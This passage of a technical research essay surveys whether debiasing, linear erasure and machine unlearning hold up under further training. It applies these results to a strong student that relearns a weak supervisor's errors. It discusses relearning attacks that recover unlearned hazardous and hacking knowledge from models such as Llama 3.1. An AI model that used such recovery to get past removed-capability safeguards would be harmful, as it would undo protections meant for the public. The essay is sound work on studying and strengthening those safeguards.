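For a weak-to-strong student, a penalty on weight changes discourages encoding the feature along any new direction, whereas a fixed projection blocks only the old one. However, the penalty also discourages useful learning, and training on the labels still reinforces the errors. In the essay example, with a fixed head of norm 1 and a penalty of $\gamma$ times the squared change in the encoder, the student would regain $1/(1+2\gamma)$ of its reliance on length, the same share that an equally strong penalty on reliance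 would leave.

Choosing which weights to hold may also matter. Jin and colleagues tried a similar penalty on the whole encoder, at strengths from $10^{-6}$ to 100, and found that it generally didn't reduce bias further. Freezing the encoder reduced bias in one of three experiments, increased it in the other two, and reduced task performance in all three. The theory for frozen encoders assumes that an exact linear erasure comes first, so these results don't contradict it.

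### How much the starting point matters

Steed, Panda and colleagues (2022) ran the closest experiment to linear erasure in *Upstream Mitigation Is Not All You Need*. They debiased RoBERTa with SentDebias, which finds the main directions of gender bias and subtracts each word embedding's component along them. They then fine-tuned the model on about 400,000 biographies with the pronouns removed. The pattern of bias across 28 occupations hardly changed. For example, the classifier was still 1.3 times as likely to recognize a surgeon whose biography originally used "he" as one whose biography used "she".

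Steed and colleagues also varied the strength of the subtraction. At 50 times the normal strength, the final pattern still had a correlation of 0.96 with the pattern in the untreated model. But subtracting at that strength reverses the gender component and makes it 49 times as large instead of erasing it, so the result at normal strength is the relevant one.

An even more informative comparison used a model with random weights, which had never learned any gender bias. After fine-tuning, its pattern of bias across occupations correlated at 0.93 with that of the pretrained model, so the fine-tuning data must have produced the pattern. This agrees with the linear theory, in which a feature can grow without remnants of its old encoding. On a second task, detecting toxic comments, the correlation was only 0.64, so the starting point had more influence there.

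Changing the later data can be difficult, though. Steed and colleagues balanced the number of "he" and "she" biographies in each occupation, but the pretrained model's bias barely changed (its correlation with the original pattern was 0.94). They point out that balancing these counts doesn't change the contexts the words appear in. Similarly, a developer who balanced weak labels for one known kind of error might leave other clues to the errors in place.

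Wang and Russakovsky (2023), in *Overwriting Pretrained Bias with Finetuning Data*, measured how the influence of pretraining depends on the amount of later data. They built image categories by combining two kinds of example, such as blond and brown hair in a "light hair" category. In that case, one model learned to recognize only blond hair in pretraining, and another only brown. They fine-tuned both models on the same mixture of the two and compared how well each recognized brown hair, using AUC, the ranking measure called AUROC earlier.

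With 128 fine-tuning images, the model that had not seen the relevant kind of example before trailed by an average of 0.124 over 12 pairs. With 1,024 images, the gap was only 0.036, so eight times as much data removed about 70% of the effect of pretraining.

This experiment concerns a missing ability, which differs somewhat from a bias that the labels reward. Wang and Russakovsky also pretrained a model to recognize gender and compared it with models pretrained on other attributes. When they fine-tuned these models to detect earrings, the difference in gender bias disappeared at around 512 images. Removing the difference took around 4,096 images for bags under the eyes, which are harder to see and more strongly correlated with gender in the data.

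The composition of the data had a large effect too. When women made up 20% of the people with eye bags in the training images, one model's false positive rate was 0.46 lower for women than for men. Raising the share to 30% reduced the difference to 0.27 and left the AUC at 0.88. At 40%, the difference was 0.05 and the AUC was 0.85. Correcting some of the labels would be a comparable change in weak supervision, and might be a better use of trusted answers than fitting an eraser.

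More fine-tuning data doesn't always remove the influence of a model's starting point. On a set of everyday photographs chosen so that objects strongly predicted gender, the difference between the gender-pretrained model and its control grew between 1,000 and 10,000 images. Wang and Russakovsky suggest that using gender remained useful on these data. Weak labels also reward the unwanted feature, so a student whose supervisor-error features were erased might copy fewer errors than an ordinary student for some time, even while it relearns to copy them.

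### Follow-ups on newer models

A limited search found no study from 2025 or 2026 that debiased a current large language model, fine-tuned it on biased data and tracked the bias during training. One reason may be that people now often give these models instructions instead of fine-tuning them. Liu, Afshari and colleagues argued in 2024 that relearning doesn't arise in models with several billion parameters when people use them this way.

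*Bias after Prompting* (2025), from Apple, confirms that a model's original bias matters much more when the model is prompted instead of fine-tuned. Across its tests of which person a pronoun refers to, the correlation between gender bias before and after prompting was at least 0.94. Prompting doesn't change the weights, so what the model learned earlier stays in place.

In *Fairness-Aware Low-Rank Adaptation Under Demographic Privacy Constraints*, Kamalaruban, Burrell and colleagues (2025) came closer to comparing one-time erasure with a constraint at every training step, using an image model with 86 million parameters. In one method, they trained a small set of additional weights to recognize a sensitive attribute such as gender, subtracted those weights from the model, and then fine-tuned it on another task. This gave no clear benefit. In another method, they left the model intact but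 added a penalty throughout fine-tuning, meant to keep the new weights orthogonal to those that recognized the attribute. This consistently reduced bias and maintained or improved task performance.

That supports continuing to constrain the model rather than editing it once, although subtracting weights may never have completely erased the attribute. *RobustDebias* (Gandhi, Singh and Hegde, 2026) also intervenes during fine-tuning, because ordinary fine-tuning often amplifies bias, but it still works mainly with BERT models.

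By contrast, *Mitigating Biases in Language Models via Bias Unlearning* (2025) suggests that fine-tuning does not always overwrite a model's starting point. It reports that its debiasing transfers between variants of the same model, and interprets this as evidence that biases from pretraining persist through fine-tuning. But transferring debiasing to an already fine-tuned model is different from fine-tuning a debiased model on data that reward the bias.

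### Where the parallel fails

Social bias differs from supervisor error in how much a model can gain by learning it. The occupations in the biography dataset come from the biographies themselves, so a model could in principle predict nearly all of them without using gender. Suppose the text identifies the occupation in 90% of biographies and gives no clue in the other 10%. In that 10%, there are equal numbers of men and women, 80% of the women are nurses, and 80% of the men are surgeons. Using gender then lowers the average loss by 0.019 nats. For the earlier supervisor that errs mostly on long questions, using the error feature lowers it by 0.24 nats, about 12 times as much.

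The labels may therefore push a student much more strongly to relearn supervisor errors than they push a model to relearn gender bias. However, gender is easy to detect from many words in a text, whereas the features that predict a supervisor's errors may be much harder to compute, which would slow their return.

Bias scores and probes also measure different things. Kaneko and colleagues compared three bias scores for word predictions with three for downstream tasks. Only two of the nine correlations were statistically significant before fine-tuning, and one afterwards. *How Gender Debiasing Affects Internal Model Representations, and Why It Matters* (2022) found that some debiasing methods reduce bias in a model's outputs without making gender harder to extract from its activations. A rising bias score could therefore mean that the model re-encoded gender, or that it began to use gender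 information it had never lost.

In *Unlabeled Debiasing in Downstream Tasks via Class-wise Low Variance Regularization*, Masoudian, Frohmann and colleagues (2024) trained small added modules in an ordinary BERT model and in a debiased one, then fitted nonlinear probes to detect gender, where chance is 50%. On biographies, the probes reached 67.0% for the ordinary model and 64.5% for the debiased one. On a dataset of tweets, gender was easier to detect in the debiased model (73.7% compared with 70.7%). They don't report probes of the debiased model before this training, so it's unclear whether the information about gender had returned or had been there all along.

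Their own remedy reduced the probes' accuracy to 59.2% and 54.4% by pulling the activations of each class towards a common center during fine-tuning. It doesn't need gender labels, which is appealing when trusted answers are scarce. But with weak labels, the classes would include the supervisor's mistakes, so the method would pull examples wrongly labeled "yes" towards correctly labeled ones and help the student copy the error.

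Few of these debiasing methods are exact linear erasures, and even a good linear erasure can leave much of the information about a feature in nonlinear form. *Shielded Representations* (Iskander, Radinsky and Belinkov, 2023) applied INLP, the iterative projection method, to a fixed set of word embeddings. A linear classifier could then identify gender with only 55% accuracy, but a nonlinear one still reached 94%. A language model debiased this way might therefore start using gender again without rebuilding the feature.

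## Relearning after unlearning and what carries over

Research on unlearning addresses more directly whether removed information is gone. Machine unlearning means changing a trained model so that it behaves as if it had never seen certain data, without retraining it from scratch. Researchers call this data the forget set, and it might include private records, a copyrighted book or instructions for building weapons. In a relearning test, researchers train the unlearned model further and measure how much of the forget set it recovers.

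If a model recovers removed information during further training on data that leave it out, the information must have survived in the model's weights. If the data include the information, the model may have learned it again. Weak labels include the supervisor's errors, so a student trained on them could relearn those errors even after a perfect erasure.

### Pruned neurons in small language models

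In *Large Language Models Relearn Removed Concepts*, Lo, Cohen and Barez (2024) fine-tuned DistilBERT, DistilGPT2 and GPT-2, all small by current standards, to find the names of people, places and organizations in text. To remove the concept of place names, they ranked the neurons by how differently each responded to place names and to other words, then deleted the top half by setting their weights to zero. They then trained the models on the same task again.

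Pruning reduced DistilBERT's F1 score, which combines precision and recall, from 0.937 to 0.034. The score rose to 0.915 after two epochs of retraining and 0.928 after eight. DistilGPT2's score fell only from 0.434 to 0.385 and passed its original level within two epochs. Pruning the same number of random neurons lowered DistilGPT2's score further, to 0.219, and recovery took about eight epochs. This makes it doubtful that the ranking found the neurons that mattered most to DistilGPT2's performance.

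When the concept came back, it was distributed differently across the layers. In DistilBERT, the last layer's share of the neurons most responsive to place names fell from 22% to 9%, while the share in the layer two before it rose from 14% to 20%. In GPT-2, these neurons ended up spread fairly evenly over the layers. Part of the shift may be automatic, because the score ranks neurons only against one another and the pruning had removed more of them from late layers.

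Neurons that took over the concept had often responded to something similar before. For example, one DistilBERT neuron had responded to "Bronze" and "Egyptian", and after two epochs it also responded to "Maltese" and "Damascus". This loosely resembles re-encoding under a fixed projection.

The retraining data were full of labeled place names, so the experiment can't show whether the models recovered old knowledge or learned the task again. The experiment is therefore weak evidence about hidden knowledge, but it is a fairly good parallel to weak supervision, where the labels also contain what someone has erased. Lo and colleagues suggest that developers may need to keep editing a model throughout retraining, and a refreshed projection is based on the same idea.

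### Training on some removed facts and testing on others

To rule out new learning, Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, used facts that nobody could infer from one another. One of their examples is whether the World Health Organization was founded in 1948 or 1949. If $Y$ is the answer, $\theta$ the trained weights and $U$ the unlearning procedure, the information is gone when

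$$I(U(\theta); Y) = 0$$

where $I$ is mutual information. In other words, if the true answer had been the other year, the unlearned weights would not be predictably different.

In their test, they make a model unlearn a set of such facts, retrain it on four fifths of them (628 questions), and measure its accuracy on the remaining fifth. Learning some dates doesn't teach a model other dates, but it can undo whatever was blocking access to the others. They applied this test to Llama 3 8B with three unlearning methods, on dates of historical events, exam questions and hazardous knowledge. In every case, the unlearned model reached at least 88% of the accuracy the original model had after the same retraining.

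That percentage somewhat overstates how much knowledge remained, because it includes lucky guesses. If the original model scores 60% on questions with four options, random guessing would still score 25%, which is a recovery rate of 42%. A recovery rate of 88% would then mean that about 79% of the accuracy above guessing had returned.

A fourth dataset, made up of invented names and birth years that the model learned by fine-tuning shortly before the unlearning, gave a different result. *The case for unlearning that removes information from LLM*, a post about the same experiments, explains that the first version of this dataset listed some names twice with different birthdays. Once the researchers fixed the error, retraining no longer recovered the unlearned birthdays, so unlearning apparently removed them from the weights.

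A student learns its supervisor's errors during fine-tuning, so they may be easier to remove than knowledge from pretraining. However, the student probably learned in pretraining to detect the features that predict the errors, such as question length.

The test doesn't work for supervisor errors because they are not independent of one another. A student trained on four fifths of the mislabeled long questions will tend to make the same mistake on the rest, whether or not its weights contained any trace of the pattern beforehand.

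### Recovery from harmless data

Some models recover unlearned information while training on data that don't contain it, which researchers call benign relearning. On an earlier benchmark, BLUR, models recovered more from data on a related topic, such as descriptions of Harry Potter when the forget set was Harry Potter trivia. But Yoon, Hong and colleagues (2026) point out in *Rethinking Benign Relearning* that BLUR's datasets differed in size, so models trained longer on some than on others. When they gave every dataset the same number of steps and used each model's best score, most of the advantage of related data disappeared. On the Harry Potter trivia, even meaningless Latin filler text led to about as much recovery as the descriptions.

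The main experiment used a Llama 2 model that had learned facts about 200 fictional authors. The researchers made the model unlearn ten of them, then checked whether further training brought back their full names. One training set asked other questions about the same ten authors, such as where they were born. The other asked for full names in nearly the same words as the test, but about authors the model had not unlearned.

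Shared wording mattered more than shared topic under all three unlearning methods. After 50 steps of gradient ascent, which trains a model to raise its loss on the forget set, retraining on questions about the same authors recovered no names, even though such questions can include the author's name. Retraining on questions with shared wording recovered names within a few steps.

Yoon and colleagues explain this by separating the stock phrases in an answer ("The full name of the author is") from the name itself. Unlearning had suppressed the stock phrases more than the names, and once training restored the phrases, the model produced the names again. When the researchers paraphrased the forget set before unlearning, the model had to suppress the names directly. After 50 steps of this unlearning, the same further training recovered none of them.

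Weak labels come with the same kind of questions, in the same format, as the data the student first learned the errors from. If an erasure only blocked the errors in that format, further training could unblock them, perhaps even if the new labels contained only random errors.

In *Erase or Hide?*, Yang, Kim and colleagues (2025) compared related and unrelated data more directly. They trained two 3-billion-parameter models to unlearn facts about celebrities, then trained them on either 10% of the forget set or 1,000 general instructions. The table shows accuracy on other forgotten facts, which was 0% before this second round of training.

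| Unlearning method | Llama 3.2, related data | Llama 3.2, unrelated data | Qwen 2.5, related data | Qwen 2.5, unrelated data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 68% | 17% | 53% | 64% |
| RMU | 53% | 14% | 42% | 24% |
| NPO | 18% | 19% | 23% | 18% |
| SSIUU | 15% | 13% | 5% | 13% |

RMU pushes the model's activations on the forget set towards a random vector, NPO trains the model to treat the forget set as bad answers, and SSIUU is the researchers' own method. When deciding how long to unlearn, they took 33% as the accuracy of random guessing. By that standard, only 2 of their 14 results with unrelated data suggest any facts returned. Related data usually brought back more, although the results depended heavily on the method.

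Yang and colleagues also measured how much each neuron raised or lowered the probability of the forgotten answers. Most unlearning methods mainly strengthened neurons that lowered it and did less to weaken those that raised it. Further training could then recover the facts by weakening the suppression. SSIUU penalizes new suppression during unlearning, so it has to reduce the influence of the neurons that raise the answer's probability.

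Unlike these methods, a linear eraser deletes a direction instead of training other neurons to counteract it. But after a one-time weight edit, later layers may still be set up to use the feature, which is also a kind of residue.

### How the edit affects what returns

How much of the erased material returns may also depend on which directions an edit changes. In *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks*, Xiao, Xu and colleagues (2026) split Llama 3.1 8B's activations on the forget set into principal components, which are directions ordered by how much the activations vary along them. Unlearning mainly changed the few dominant components that accounted for most of the variance, and relearning often reversed more than 90% of that change. Changes to the minor components were much more persistent.

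Their explanation comes from a linear approximation of training. After $T$ steps of relearning, the share of the change that training has reversed along component $k$ is roughly

$$1 - e^{-c\,\sigma_k^2\,T}$$

where $\sigma_k^2$ is the variance of the activations along that component and $c$ is a constant. Suppose relearning has reversed 90% of the change along a dominant component. Along a component with a hundredth of the variance, it has reversed only 2.3%.

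They therefore removed the dominant components before computing the unlearning loss, so that unlearning would concentrate on the minor ones. This change alone made little difference after retraining. On questions about hacking, the original model scored 57.6%. A model unlearned with RMU scored 28.7% before retraining and 54.6% after it. With the change, the retrained model still scored 53.9%.

The method worked better when combined with CIR, which removes dominant components from the gradients. RMU with CIR had 50.5% accuracy after retraining, and adding the new method lowered this to 43.3%. The best combination used a different unlearning loss and had 31.6% accuracy, compared with 25% for guessing. Xiao and colleagues tested recovery the way Deeb and Roger did, so the retraining data never contained the answers to the test questions.

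Ataee and Triantafillou (2026), in *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE*, averaged the squared gradient of the forget-set loss for each weight and compared these averages before and after unlearning. Across 11 unlearned versions of Llama 3.1 8B, larger changes in these averages were associated with more recovery (a rank correlation of 0.65).

This evidence is limited because three of the methods had hardly changed the model, so there was nothing to recover. Five others had changed it substantially without breaking it. These all scored between 6.1% and 7.6% on this measure, but their recovery ranged from 6 to 30 percentage points. The size of the change helps to identify edits that did almost nothing, but it is little help in predicting which of the others will last.

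The remaining three models recovered at most 1.2 percentage points, because unlearning had ruined their general performance. Low recovery is a good sign only if the model still works. Evaluating a weak-to-strong student therefore requires measuring its accuracy against correct answers as well as the number of supervisor errors it copies.

### Relearning a painter's style

Experiments on image models show how much erasure methods can differ in resisting relearning. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Models via Simulating Brain Functional Localization*, tested six ways of removing Van Gogh's style from Stable Diffusion 1.4. They added a small set of weights to each edited model and trained only those for 100 steps on images in that style. They measured the erasure rate, the share of generated images in which a classifier doesn't detect the style.

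The erasure rate fell from 92% to 72.5% with AdvUnlearn. With the researchers' own method, CeFlune, it fell from 99% to 6.5% after 50 steps and to zero after 100. The other four methods ended between 1.5% and 18.5%. CeFlune had resisted attacks through the model's inputs better than the other methods tested, including AdvUnlearn, so resistance to such attacks evidently doesn't reliably predict how well erasure survives changes to the weights.

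AdvUnlearn edits the part of the model that processes the prompt, while the new weights were in the part that produces the image. This may be why more of its erasure survived. If so, training the whole model could give a different result.

The images used for retraining contained the style itself, so the experiment doesn't show that the other methods had only hidden it. *Erased or Dormant?* (Liu and Zhang, 2025) has the same problem. It found that erased concepts often returned after brief fine-tuning, and concluded that the models had kept them in a latent form. But one of its tests used DreamBooth, a technique for teaching an image model a new subject from a few pictures, so that test could bring a concept back even if the erasure was complete.

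### The never-trained control

These image experiments lack a control model that never held the information and trains on the same data as the edited one. Deeb and Roger raise this problem for tests that count the steps until a model recovers, because without a baseline nobody can tell whether a given number of steps is few or many. Their own test similarly requires that training on the available facts not improve accuracy on the others in a model that hasn't learned either set.

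Psychologists use the word savings for how much faster people relearn something they once knew. For an erased model, one can define it as

$$\text{savings} = \frac{T_{\text{never}} - T_{\text{erased}}}{T_{\text{never}}}$$

where each $T$ is the number of training steps a model needs to reach the same level. Suppose a student that never learned its supervisor's errors needs 1,000 steps on the weak labels before it copies half of them, while an erased student needs 400. The savings are 60%, so something that survived the erasure must have helped. If the erased student also needs 1,000 steps, the savings are zero and the erasure left nothing useful behind. But that student still copies half of the errors by step 1,000.

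Unlearning researchers would count zero savings as a success, but it would not keep a student free of its supervisor's errors, because the labels would still teach them at the normal speed. In the two-layer linear theory, one example is a student in the essay model with unit coefficients that has learned to mark quality correctly but has never encoded length. The table shows how long each student takes to reach half of the supervisor's reliance on length, at a step size of 0.001.

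| Student | Steps to half reliance | Savings |
|---|---|---|
| Never encoded length | about 610 | – |
| Erased by a fixed projection | about 610 | 0% |
| Erased by a weight edit, head unedited | about 330 | about 45% |

The fixed projection removes every advantage of having learned the feature before, but the feature still returns, at the same speed as a new one would form. The weight edit leaves part of that advantage in the head.

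The small logic networks of Kodama and colleagues allow a rough comparison outside this theory. Erased clauses came back in a median of 10 epochs, while fresh networks trained without the clause hadn't acquired it after 60. The savings were therefore above 80%, so most of the speed in that case came from what the edit had left behind. Steed and colleagues tested a model with random weights and showed that data can produce a bias without any residue, but they compared only the final bias, not the speed.

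A never-trained control for weak supervision can lack only the connection between length and the supervisor's errors, since any pretrained student can probably already detect length. One could train a copy of the student on correct answers instead of weak labels, then apply the same eraser to both, so that neither has an advantage from the directions it removes. Both students would then train on the same weak labels. They should start with similar task accuracy, because accuracy also affects how fast an erased feature returns.

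Suppose that after 400 steps on weak labels, the erased student copies 50% of the supervisor's errors and the control copies 25%. The control's 25% is what a student can learn from the labels alone, and the difference comes from residue left after erasure. Training further copies of both students on the random-error labels suggested earlier would also help. If the erased student starts to make the supervisor's particular mistakes during this training and the control doesn't, then training in the familiar format has revived something the eraser missed.

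### What applies to weak labels

Fast recovery probably carries over to erased supervisor errors. Models regained pruned concepts within two epochs and a painter's style within 100 steps when the training data rewarded what had been removed, and weak labels also reward the supervisor's errors. The exact numbers won't transfer, because those errors may be harder to learn than place names or brushstrokes. But a study that first measures the student after a full epoch could miss the entire recovery.

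Redistribution should also carry over, since it doesn't depend on why the information returns. Lo and colleagues found place names in layers that had contributed less before, and the linear theory predicts new directions within a layer. Researchers would therefore need to fit new probes at several layers.

The composition of the training data matters both in relearning after unlearning and in continued training on weak labels. After unlearning, data in the right format can restore access to knowledge that is still in the weights. Weak labels can do the same and also teach the errors directly. Changing the format of the questions before continuing training might slow the return of any error features left after erasure, but training would still reward the model for predicting the errors.

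The robustness results carry over least to weak-to-strong training. SSIUU, paraphrased forget sets and edits to minor components all held up against further training that was small, unrelated or missing the tested facts, whereas weak-to-strong training can involve tens of thousands of labels, a large share of which may contain the error pattern.

In the earlier example, relearning had reversed 2.3% of the change along a minor component by the time it had reversed 90% along a dominant one. Under the formula from Xiao and colleagues, 30 times as many steps would reverse about half of the change along the minor component. Xiao and colleagues argue that minor components would resist even unlimited relearning, because the gradients along them average out across a batch. That is plausible when the training data contain only unrelated facts. But supervisor errors that share a feature push the weights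 in a consistent direction, so their gradients would not average out.
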